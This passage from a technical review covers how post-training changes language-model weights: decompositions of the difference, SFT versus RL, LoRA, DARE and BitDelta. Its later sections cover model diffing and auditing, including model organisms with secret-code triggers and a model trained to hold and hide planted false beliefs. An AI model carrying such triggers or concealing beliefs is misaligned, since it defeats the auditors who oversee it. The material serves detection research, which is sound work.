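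Converting $P$ back gives $U_0PV_0^\top$, which is the part of the change that uses only the base matrix's own input and output directions. Splitting $P$ into its diagonal and the rest, and adding whatever $P$ misses, gives three parts:

$$\Delta W=\underbrace{U_0\,\text{diag}(P)\,V_0^\top}_{\text{reshaping}}+\underbrace{U_0\big(P-\text{diag}(P)\big)V_0^\top}_{\text{rotation}}+\underbrace{\Delta W-U_0PV_0^\top}_{\text{routing}}$$

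The three parts are orthogonal when flattened into vectors, so their squared norms add up to the squared norm of the whole change.

Take a base matrix with two outputs, three inputs and singular values 3 and 1, and a small change to it:

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.1&0.2\\0.2&0.1&-0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The base matrix sends the first input to the first output with strength 3 and the second input to the second output with strength 1. It ignores the third input. Its singular directions are simply the coordinate axes, so $P$ is the first two columns of $\Delta W$:

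- Reshaping is the diagonal of $P$, 0.3 and 0.1. It raises the strengths to 3.3 and 1.1, a uniform scaling by 1.1 like the one He and Cao describe.
- Rotation is the other two entries of $P$, 0.1 and 0.2. They let each of the first two inputs influence the other's output.
- Routing is the last column, 0.2 and −0.1, which connects the input that the base matrix ignored.

The squared entries of the three parts sum to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, so reshaping accounts for half of the change and the other two parts for a quarter each.

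"Rotation" is a loose name, because adding only the off-diagonal entries also moves the singular values slightly, from 3 and 1 to about 3.012 and 0.989. For small changes this effect is second-order, whereas the diagonal entries shift each singular value by about $P_{ii}$.

Qi and colleagues applied this to twelve chains of models. Routing made up roughly 26% to 59% of the squared change, but they point out that this share mostly depends on the shape of the matrices. A square matrix has no ignored directions, so its routing part is always zero. In Llama 3 8B, random changes of equal relative size in every matrix would put about 52% of the total into routing, close to the measured shares of 50% for SFT and 51% for PPO. So a large routing share doesn't show that post-training concentrates its changes in directions the base model ignored.

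### Reconciling the results on SFT and RL

In every step that Qi and colleagues examined, the cosine between the old and new lists of singular values was at least 0.99993. That lowest value came from an SFT run that had changed the weights by 29%. They also found that reshaping doesn't cleanly separate SFT from RL, since it made up at most 1.1% of the squared change in nine of eleven SFT runs and in all but one of the RL runs. This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that SFT distorts the spectrum and RL preserves it.

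Part of the conflict arises because the cosine ignores uniform scaling and doesn't measure the singular directions. If SFT multiplied every singular value by 1.36, the cosine would stay at 1, while the normalised spectral shift would be 0.36. This is close to what happened to the attention output matrices in the 1.5B model distilled from R1. Qi and colleagues' stricter measure, the largest shift in any singular value divided by the matrix's largest singular value, does detect this scaling. They report an average of 7.9% for this model. He and Cao's scaling factors imply an average of 7.8%, nearly two thirds of which comes from the attention output matrices.

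On this stricter measure, the two papers largely agree. The last column gives reshaping's share of the squared change.

| Step | Relative change | Largest singular-value shift | Reshaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, SFT | 0.006 | 0.04% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 0.007 | 0.03% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B, SFT | 0.073 | 0.62% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO | 0.002 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, SFT on R1's answers | 0.192 | 7.92% | 20.4% |
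| Qwen3 8B, SFT (Klear-Reasoner) | 0.290 | 8.63% | 14.9% |
| Klear-Reasoner 8B, RL | 0.002 | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The spectrum shifts more when the update is larger. An SFT run with an update as small as a typical DPO run's changed the spectrum about as little, and in OLMo 2 the shift was roughly proportional to update size for both SFT and DPO. The two SFT runs with a large reshaping part are heavy distillations, and Zhu and colleagues used both in their comparison. The contrast they found holds for those models but doesn't extend to all SFT.

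Stable singular values are also weaker evidence of steering than they seem, because a random change would leave them almost unchanged too. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a random change would put only about 0.02% of its squared size on the diagonal.

The findings still conflict on UniReason, the pair of 14B models trained separately, one with SFT and the other with RL. Zhu and colleagues find the same contrast between SFT and RL updates that they report elsewhere. Qi and colleagues find the two updates nearly identical, with relative sizes of 0.084 and 0.0825 and a cosine of 0.98 between their rotation parts. They infer that the choice of algorithm hardly matters once data and compute are matched.

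A mistake in the subtraction is more likely. Qi and colleagues list the starting model as Qwen3 14B, which Alibaba had already post-trained, while Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3 14B Base. If Zhu and colleagues are right, both differences contain a large shared offset between the two Qwen models. Suppose this offset has size 0.0825, RL added almost nothing, and SFT added a step of 0.016 at right angles to the offset. The SFT difference would then have size 0.084, and the cosine would be 0.98, as reported. The same mistake may affect a web-research agent, the one RL run with a larger reshaping part (3.3%). The papers again list different starting models, and the agent's relative change of 0.081 is far above the 0.001 to 0.005 of the other runs that went straight from a base model to RL.

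### Why low-rank adapters can match full RL training

LoRA, the adapter method from Verma's 32B run, freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W'=W+\gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the change has rank at most $r$. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B with RL on mathematics problems, tuning the learning rate separately for each rank (*LoRA Without Regret*, 2025). Even rank-one adapters matched the performance of full training, with a best learning rate about ten times higher.

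Thinking Machines explains this by how little information RL supplies. A correct-or-incorrect reward carries at most one bit per answer, so about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters. The adapter therefore has enough room for this information, though training might still not find a good solution within it.

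It also leaves open why full training produces a high-rank change if a low-rank one would do. Suppose a matrix only needs to change its output by $y$ for a single input $x$. The rank-one change $yx^\top/\|x\|^2$ does this. So does

$$\Delta W=\frac{yx^\top}{\|x\|^2}+N$$

for any matrix $N$ with $Nx=0$, and $N$ can raise the rank to the maximum or just below it. Full training has nothing that specifically removes $N$, so it can accumulate noise there, while a rank-one adapter has no room for it. Real models have to get many inputs right at once, but they also have many layers in which to do so.

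Zhu and colleagues suggest that adapters succeed because they can approximate the update that full RL would make. The robot-control experiments in *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models* count against this. Adapters performed about as well as full RL, but their weight changes had a cosine similarity near zero with those of full RL. When the researchers cut the full-RL update to rank 64 after training, success fell from 94.1% to 87.0%. They think small errors compounded from layer to layer, whereas an adapter's layers learn to work together during training. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different singular value decompositions.

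The directions available to an adapter may matter more than their number. Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that starts from the principal directions of the pretrained matrix, in 200-step RL runs on two models. PiSSA brought no clear gain and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. This result fits their view that RL works better away from principal directions. Unlike the overlap counts, it doesn't depend on which changes are visible in bf16.

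Low-rank adapters (LoRA) have clearer limits in SFT than in RL, because each SFT training token can carry information. Thinking Machines found that LoRA fell behind full training once the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, and that large batches hurt LoRA more than full training, whatever the adapter's rank. It also found that adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLPs with about the same number of parameters, in both SFT and RL.

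Later RL experiments found less consistent effects of rank. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), which limited each run to 24 hours, rank 256 gave Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct better training rewards than lower ranks but made Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B unstable. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that GRPO on Qwen3 8B worked about equally well at low ranks, got worse at rank 64 and collapsed at 128 and above. The collapsed adapters used only a small fraction of their nominal rank. That experiment used one protocol and one random seed for every rank. Thinking Machines chose the best learning rate for each rank and saw almost identical training on Qwen3 8B Base, so the collapse may come from the training settings rather than high rank itself.

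## Which part of the weight difference carries the new behaviour

A weight can change during post-training without helping to produce the new behaviour. To find out which changes matter, researchers test models that have only part of the weight difference. They may train only a chosen subset of the weights, or they may take a finished difference and delete part of it, compress it, or add one component of it to the base model.

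These experiments test whether part of the weight difference is sufficient for the behaviour, meaning that the base model shows the behaviour when that part is added, or necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears without it. Suppose a model gives a new answer whenever $a+b>0.5$, and training moves both weights from 0 to 1. Either change is then sufficient and neither is necessary. Someone who tested only $a$ would correctly find that it can carry the behaviour, but would be wrong to conclude that $b$ has no role.

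### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues ran full training once and marked every weight that had changed by the end. They then repeated the run from the starting checkpoint with the same data, settings and number of steps, but set the gradient of every unmarked weight to zero.

| Training | Weights equal in the two models (within $10^{-5}$) | Score, full training | Score, marked weights only |
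|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on Tülu 3 8B | 94.0% | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 90.5% | 69.8 | 72.2 |

The DPO scores are averages over five reasoning and knowledge tests, and the PRIME scores are from MATH-500. Mukherjee and colleagues infer that training only the marked subnetwork produces an "effectively identical" model, and that the other weights contribute little to the optimisation.

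Much of the agreement between the two models is guaranteed because the mask comes from the finished first run. The unmarked weights did not change in that run, and the second run holds them at their starting values, so they are the same in both models. All the disagreement is therefore among the marked weights. If these made up a fifth of the total, as in the released Tülu 3 DPO model, the 6% mismatch means that about 30% of them ended at a different value. The same assumption gives nearly half for PRIME.

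The two models match completely at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, but this is a weak test. A relative change of 0.002, typical of a DPO step, moves a weight of 0.02 by only about $4\times10^{-5}$, so most weights in the untrained checkpoint would also pass.

The similar scores are also unsurprising, because freezing a weight whose bf16 value never changes doesn't affect the computation. The other weights therefore receive nearly the same gradients, and the second run roughly repeats the first. Freezing does affect the computation for weights that changed for a while and then returned to their old value.

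The experiment supports the view that changes hidden by rounding matter little. It doesn't show that the marked weights are special, which would require a comparison with a random set of the same size. The higher scores are weak evidence of a benefit, since 2.4 points on MATH-500 is 12 problems out of 500.

### Choosing the weights before training

The masks in Zhu and colleagues' freezing experiments avoid this circularity because they depend only on the model's weights before RL. In a 1.5B model, training only the principal half of the weights or only the other half came within 3.2 points of full training after 500 steps. Their tables don't include the starting model's score, so the share of the improvement that each half recovered is unknown.

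They also combined the non-principal weights with the small ones, which made a mask of 74% of the weights, and compared it with a random mask of the same size in each layer:

| Weights that RL could change | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| all | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| non-principal or small (74%) | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| random (74%) | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Zhu and colleagues tracked the KL divergence from the starting model during training as a measure of progress. Training with the combined mask followed the divergence curve of full training most closely, while training only the principal half made the divergence rise slowly. They conclude that one can identify the weights needed for RL without training the model first.

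The random mask weakens that conclusion, because it came within about two points of full training. At 500 steps, nearly all of the combined mask's lead over the random one comes from AIME 2024, a test with 30 problems. On the other three tests, the two masks are within 0.4 points of each other. The choice of weights may matter somewhat, but RL seems to work with many different sets of weights.

### Adding back reshaping, rotation and routing

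Qi and colleagues tested the weight differences after training instead of restricting training. They added the reshaping, rotation and routing parts to the earlier checkpoint separately, then added rotation and routing together to leave out only reshaping. They scored each model on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding the complete difference raised the average score by at least one point in 25 of the 28 training steps tested.

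Without reshaping, 24 of those 25 models stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model. The exception was the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek R1, which lost 20.3 points. It kept changing direction without reaching an answer, and it used the word "Wait" an average of 171.7 times per answer, up from 46.4. Later RL runs that started from this distilled model didn't depend on reshaping in the same way.

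Most of these tests provide little evidence on whether reshaping matters, because only the two heavily distilled models had much of it to remove. Qi and colleagues checked this by also deleting an equally large part of the weight difference in a random direction. In most models, both deletions had effects within about three points, too small to distinguish from noise.

Only the two heavily distilled models allow a real comparison, and their results conflict. In the Qwen3 8B model that became Klear-Reasoner, deleting reshaping lowered the score by 4.3 points and the random deletion lowered it by 15.2, so reshaping mattered much less than expected from its size. In the 1.5B model, deleting reshaping lowered the score more than the random deletion did.

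He and Cao found that the 1.5B model's attention output matrices grew, which may explain the exception. Deleting reshaping roughly undoes that growth. The rest of the difference was trained alongside the stronger attention output and may not work properly without it.

The rotation and routing parts give clearer evidence of redundancy. Either part alone often recovered most of the improvement from RL, and combining them added only a little, even though the two are orthogonal. Routing is zero in every square matrix, so where the query and attention output matrices are square, a model with only the routing part keeps both as they were before RL. It can still perform well.

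The results for SFT were less regular. One part, usually rotation, was often clearly better than the other, and in some models one part alone did better than both together. These results are for mathematics scores, even in models trained mainly to follow instructions, so other behaviours could depend on different parts.

### Dropping most of an SFT difference at random

The earlier evidence for redundancy comes mainly from SFT. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced DARE (drop and rescale) in *Language Models are Super Mario* and used it to merge several fine-tuned models into one. DARE sets each entry of the weight difference to zero with probability $p$ and divides the remaining entries by $1-p$. At $p=0.9$, about a tenth of the changes remain, each ten times as large as before.

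Rescaling preserves the average output of each matrix. For an entry $\Delta w_{ij}$ and input $x_j$, the expected contribution after dropping is

$$p\cdot 0+(1-p)\,\frac{\Delta w_{ij}}{1-p}\,x_j=\Delta w_{ij}\,x_j$$

The expected sum over all inputs is therefore the same as before. Yu and colleagues stop at this average, but a single random draw can land far from it. Since the entries are dropped independently, the variance of one output is

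$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j \Delta w_{ij}^2\,x_j^2$$

The effect of this noise depends on whether the contributions push an output in the same direction. If 4,096 equal contributions all do, the noise at $p=0.9$ is less than 5% of the change that training made to the output. If their signs are random, the noise is typically about three times as large as that change. DARE therefore works best where many small changes push an output in the same direction. Wider matrices have more contributions to average over, which may partly explain why larger models tolerate more dropping.

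In the experiments, dropping 90% of the weight difference usually did little harm. WizardMath 70B, a mathematics model fine-tuned from Llama 2, still performed well with 99% dropped, but the 7B and 13B versions failed at that level. Performance usually got worse if the remaining difference was not rescaled. In WizardMath 7B with 90% dropped, the cosine similarity between the original and altered hidden states fell to about 0.68 without rescaling but stayed above 0.95 with it.

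Keeping the largest changes usually worked less well than keeping random ones, so the size of a weight's change is a poor guide to its importance. Rescaling the largest changes after dropping the rest worked even worse. With 70% of the difference dropped, rescaling cut the 7B mathematics model's GSM8K score from 46.7 to 0.4. If the changes follow a bell curve, the largest 30% contain about 58% of the total movement, so dividing them by 0.3 makes the total nearly twice what it was before any changes were dropped.

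### Where random dropping fails

DARE fails when the difference is large. WizardCoder-Python 13B was trained from a version of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 further trained on 500 billion tokens of code. Most of WizardCoder's weights differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but its weights often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues dropped just 10% of the differences between WizardCoder and Llama 2, the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 63.4 to zero. They recommend DARE only when most changes are below about 0.002.

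The variance formula explains why. Relative to the weights of the earlier model, the random error that DARE introduces has a typical size of

$$\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the relative norm of the difference. For a difference of 2%, dropping 90% adds an error of about 6% and dropping 99% adds one of about 20%. For the 29% difference in the SFT step of Klear-Reasoner, dropping 90% would add an error of 87%, so DARE would probably ruin that model. The random deletion that cost this model 15.2 points was only about 11% of the size of its weights. The early results on redundancy therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for heavy reasoning distillation.

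Yu and colleagues also dropped 10% of the fine-tuned weights themselves, rather than of the difference, and WizardMath 13B's GSM8K score fell from 64.2 to 0.4. They take this to confirm that the pretrained model already has the knowledge and that SFT unlocks abilities rather than adding new ones. But the result mostly reflects the size of the change to the weights. Dropping a tenth of the full weights and rescaling the rest adds an error of 33%, far more than dropping nine tenths of a 2% difference. A small difference would be easier to compress whether it unlocked an old ability or taught a new one.

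### Keeping only the signs

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, kept a little information about every weight instead of full information about a few. They replaced each matrix's difference with

$$\widehat{\Delta W}=\alpha\,\text{sign}(\Delta W)$$

where $\alpha$ starts as the average absolute change in that matrix. Every weight then moves by the same distance, up or down. They also adjusted the single number $\alpha$ for each matrix so that the compressed model's output scores matched those of the fine-tuned model on 800 short samples of web text.

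Their tests included Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with both SFT and RLHF. For the 7B version they also kept only the difference's largest singular directions:

| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | 39.0 | 13.6 | not given |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| Base plus signs, average scale | 41.1 | 18.3 | 6.31 |
| Base plus signs, adjusted scale | 45.0 | 20.2 | 6.47 |
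| Base plus top 128 directions | 43.9 | 17.8 | 5.68 |
| Base plus top 16 directions | 42.6 | 7.1 | 4.73 |

With adjusted scales, the signs of the weight differences recovered 94% of the chat model's gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but only 73% of its gain on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, which is fair for the scores themselves but understates how much of the improvement from post-training was lost.

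Adjusting the scales matters more in some models than in others. In Llama 2 70B Chat, the signs with unadjusted scales scored 41.6 on TruthfulQA, below the base model's 44.8. Adjusting the scales raised the score to 51.4.

If the changes in a matrix follow a bell curve, keeping only their signs and giving them all one common size reproduces $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the squared difference. That helps explain why such crude compression works. Its success shows that the exact sizes of the changes are largely dispensable, but not that most of the changes are, because the method keeps the direction in which every weight moved. It would also suit a single RL step poorly, because it changes every weight, while the RL step leaves most stored values unchanged.

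For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 128 directions stored in 16-bit numbers take the same space as one sign per weight. Before any adjustment, the 128 directions scored higher than the signs on TruthfulQA and lower on MT-Bench, but after adjustment the signs scored higher on all three tests. The robot-control models described earlier lost less performance when researchers cut a full RL update to its top 64 directions. The strongest directions can therefore hold a large part of what training added, but the share varies with the model and the task.

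### How few token choices RL changes

Redundancy in the weights is easier to understand if the new behaviour depends on few decisions. *Sparse but Critical* reports that RL left next-token probabilities almost unchanged at most positions. To test how much the remaining positions matter, the researchers generated answers with one version of Qwen2.5 32B, but took the next token from another version wherever the two versions' probabilities differed enough. They repeated this with limits on how many tokens could come from the other version.

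| Answers generated mainly by | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with tokens from the SimpleRL model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL model, with tokens from the base model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base model, with tokens from the DAPO model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO model, with tokens from the base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

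The accuracies are for AIME 2024. SimpleRL, like DAPO, is an RL recipe. Replacing a few dozen token choices is enough to give the base model the SimpleRL model's accuracy, or to make the SimpleRL model lose it. The effect grows gradually with the number of replacements, so no single token is decisive.

At positions where an RL model and its base model clearly disagreed, the RL model's first-choice token was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the same base model changed token probabilities at many more positions than RL did.

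The 38 tokens are only part of what the model learned from RL. The experiment runs both models at every position to find where their choices differ, so the RL model supplies the locations as well as the tokens. Most of what it learned may be when to depart from the base model's choice.

The results suggest why different partial updates can have similar effects, though they don't identify any weights either. If the base model already ranks the better token second or third, a small increase in that token's probability may be enough to put it first, and changes in many parts of the network could produce that increase. This would fit the finding that rotation and routing often work separately after RL, although nobody has tested the connection directly.

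### Sufficient parts and stored behaviour

DARE keeps a random tenth of the SFT difference, and two independent random tenths have, on average, only a tenth of their weights in common. Many nearly separate subsets of the same difference should therefore be able to carry the behaviour, so it would be arbitrary to call any one of them the place where the behaviour is stored.

But a random tenth includes changes from every layer and almost every row, so it can preserve the combined effect of thousands of small changes even if that effect has only one important direction in weight space. DARE therefore shows that individual entries are replaceable, but the behaviour could still depend on a single pattern spread across them. The rotation and routing results show more than this, because those two parts point in different directions and can each be sufficient after RL.

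When Zhu and colleagues retrained each half of a model separately, each run could find its own solution. Their result therefore shows that either half can learn much of the task, but not that full training puts a copy of the solution in both.

Deleting part of the weight difference doesn't establish where a behaviour is located either. If the behaviour survives, another part may have taken over. If it disappears, the deletion may have upset the balance between the remaining parts, as it may have done in the distilled 1.5B model. To support a claim about location, researchers need to test whether the part is both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour, compare it with random changes of the same size, and look for other parts that work equally well.

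## Reading a weight difference for what was learned

The tests of partial updates measured behaviours that researchers already knew to look for, such as mathematical skill. An auditor often doesn't know what to look for. The developer may not have published the training data, and post-training may have taught the model something nobody intended. Researchers call the search for such changes between two checkpoints model diffing. They usually test their methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known quirk, so that they can check their findings against it.

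In the results so far, fine-tuning on one narrow subject leaves traces that reveal the subject even when the model reads unrelated text. The same method of looking for traces found no clear ones after ordinary chat training in most of the models tried.

### Training a model to describe its own weight difference

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter that makes a model describe how fine-tuning changed it, a method they call diff interpretation tuning.

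They began by making 4,760 weight differences whose meaning they knew. Each was a rank-one LoRA adapter for the same starting model $M$, and each made the model work one topic, such as basketball, into its answers, but only if the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained a single rank-16 adapter $A$ on 4,660 of these differences. In each training example the model carried one difference $\Delta_i$ together with $A$, the question $q$ was "What topic were you trained on?", and the loss was the ordinary SFT loss on the correct topic $y_i$:

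$$\mathcal{L}(A)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_{M+\Delta_i+A}(y_i\mid q)$$

A language model then graded the answers for the 100 remaining differences on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen3 4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when asked the same question without it. Another model, guessing from the replies to 20 ordinary questions, scored 1.38. None of these prompts contained the secret code. The adapter did almost as well (4.58 to 4.66) when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. It also worked to some extent on differences from full fine-tuning, though less well for Qwen3 4B than for Gemma 3 4B.

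A second adapter learned to name the headline behind a set of invented news stories and scored 4.22. Neither adapter worked on the other's task, with the topic adapter scoring 1.25 on news and the news adapter 1.22 on topics. An auditor would therefore need to know roughly what kind of change to expect, and then build thousands of examples of it for that particular starting model. Every training example for the topic adapter also had a hidden topic, so it could not learn to answer "none". If it names a topic for an unfamiliar model, that is only weak evidence that the model has a hidden topic.

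The method also failed to recover the triggers. Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and it got 0 out of 100 right in each of five models. They suspect that this task is inherently harder because a model might recognize a code without storing it in readable form, just as a program can check a password against a scrambled copy. Even a correct description of what a model can do may therefore leave out what triggers the behavior.

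### Traces in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare activations instead of weights. They run both checkpoints on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens. At each position $j$ they average the difference over the $N$ samples:

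$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\big)$$

They then translate this average into words in two ways. The first applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the average and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The second, called Patchscope, inserts the average into a prompt in which the model has been repeating words and records the word the model predicts next. They also steer the tuned model by adding a multiple of the average to its activations while it answers everyday requests.

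One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its average difference translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and with steering, a request for a joke about a barista produced something about a "cozy cat coffee".

To measure how useful such traces are, Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They tested 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful advice, six played a game that involved hiding a word, and one was the cat lover. The agent's answer generally needed only the broad subject, or something close to it, to score 2 out of 5, but it needed details to score 4.

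| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and 5 test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Traces only | 82% | 24% |
| No traces, 50 test prompts | 39% | 1% |

They think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a constant push towards cake lowers the loss on all of them, so the model learns to apply it everywhere. To test this, they replaced only the part of the tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tried. On ordinary text, it fell in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the push was harmful there. It rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B, but control replacements also raised it.

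Mixing in unrelated text weakened the trace. With 40,000 synthetic documents, adding even 4,000 samples of web text made a clear difference, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above 2. Llama 3.2 1B learned the false facts less well when the text was mixed, which may explain part of its weaker trace. The drop in learning was much smaller in the other two models.

### Why chat training is harder to read

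The same paper compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The activation difference was no more informative than the activations of either model alone, with a partial exception at one position in Qwen3 1.7B. The grader marked seven Chinese tokens there as relevant, but they were phrases like "on this basis", which could come from almost any formal text.

Small weight changes don't explain this result, since Wang measured an average change of 4.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. Chat training doesn't hide the traces of narrow tuning either. Minder, Slocum and colleagues compared a narrowly tuned chat model with the original base model, so the difference also included all of the chat training, and their agent did about as well as before.

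A more likely reason is that the method averages over contexts. Suppose chat training taught 100 behaviours, each active in a different 1% of contexts, and each shifting the activations by the same length $L$ in its own perpendicular direction. The average shift would then have length $0.1L$, and each behaviour would contribute only $0.01L$ to it, compared with $L$ for a behaviour active in every context. Broad data and mixed objectives would both shrink the average shift in this way, and the mixing experiment supports this for broad data. Nobody has yet separated the two by varying the number of objectives while keeping the variety of the text fixed.

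The result also depends on where the researchers looked, since a tendency to refuse dangerous requests may leave no mark on the first five tokens of a web page. The test was also less sharp than the one for narrow training. The developers haven't published the chat data, so the grader could compare tokens only with a generic description of chat training, which doesn't suggest an obvious list of relevant words as cake baking does.

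Newer work suggests that some of the weak results come from the choice of method. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and tuned models' logits, the next-token scores that go into the softmax. At each position in a sample of text, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after tuning, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. A token can rank highly overall even if its score rises in only a tenth of contexts, whereas averaging might hide it.

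On a cake-baking version of Qwen3 1.7B, this method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixing ratio, including two parts web text to one part synthetic documents. But the true gap may be smaller, because the comparison used the output matrix to translate the activations, an approach that Minder, Slocum and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope.

Kocher and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" appeared in 12.5% of positions, and one of the planted beliefs was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The results depended on the text used. Multilingual text revealed a belief about colour words in Spanish answers,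 and school mathematics problems revealed one about writing probabilities as odds.

A detection rate of one third is generous, because the researchers had the list of beliefs when they matched the tokens. An auditor who saw "chocolate", "math" and "population" would have good leads but would still have to work out what the model believed about them. The method did detect one fairly broad kind of training. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", which fits the way R1 reasons.

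### Features that only look new

Another approach tries to list the concepts a model uses and find the ones that post-training added. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and writes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call the entries latents or features, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models at once. For a text $x$, feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j(x)$ but a separate direction in each model:

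$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}$$

The vectors $b$ are constants. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ shrinks to zero while $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ stays long, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. To keep the dictionary sparse, the original training loss adds an L1 penalty of $f_j(x)\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$ for each feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this penalty can make a feature the base model already has look new in two ways.

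**Complete shrinkage** happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose the feature's strength is 1, and the ideal length of its direction is 2.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. Minimising the squared error plus a penalty of 1 per unit of length shortens each direction by 0.5, or to zero if it is shorter than that. The lengths become 1.5 and 0, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model also represents the concept, a fifth as strongly.

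**Latent decoupling** happens because the penalty is $f\|d^{\text{base}}\|+f\|d^{\text{chat}}\|$ whether the two models share one feature or each have a separate one. The crosscoder can therefore store the same concept twice, which makes it look as if chat training had removed one feature and added another.

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues measured how much of a supposedly new feature the base model's activations already contain. They fitted the best multiplier $\beta$ for the feature's chat direction in each model $m$ and took the ratio:

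$$\beta_j^{m}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{m}(x_i)\big\|^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They also computed the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs, where decoupling appears, and for the part it misses, where shrinkage appears.

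In Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder with the original penalty labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them showed one of the two artefacts. Using BatchTopK instead largely fixed the problem. This rule allows only a fixed number of active features per batch of text, so storing a concept twice takes up two of those places, and it does not directly penalise length. The remaining features were easier to interpret and responded to false information, personal questions and various grounds for refusal.

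Chat training therefore leaves readable changes in this model. This crosscoder was trained on both chat data and web text, and it can represent a feature that is active only in some conversations. An average over web pages would miss such a feature.

Crosscoders can also miss a real change. According to Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, narrow fine-tuning alters activations so rarely and so slightly that a crosscoder lowers its loss more by using its features to represent what the models share. They added a loss term that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations from unshared features alone. On ten model organisms, the modified crosscoder matched the activation-difference method. By default, they trained it partly on the fine-tuning data, which an auditor usually wouldn't have, but they report similar results without that data.

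It is still unclear how much these internal methods add to a careful reading of outputs. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model asked to describe behavioural differences did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

### Monitoring the leading directions of the difference

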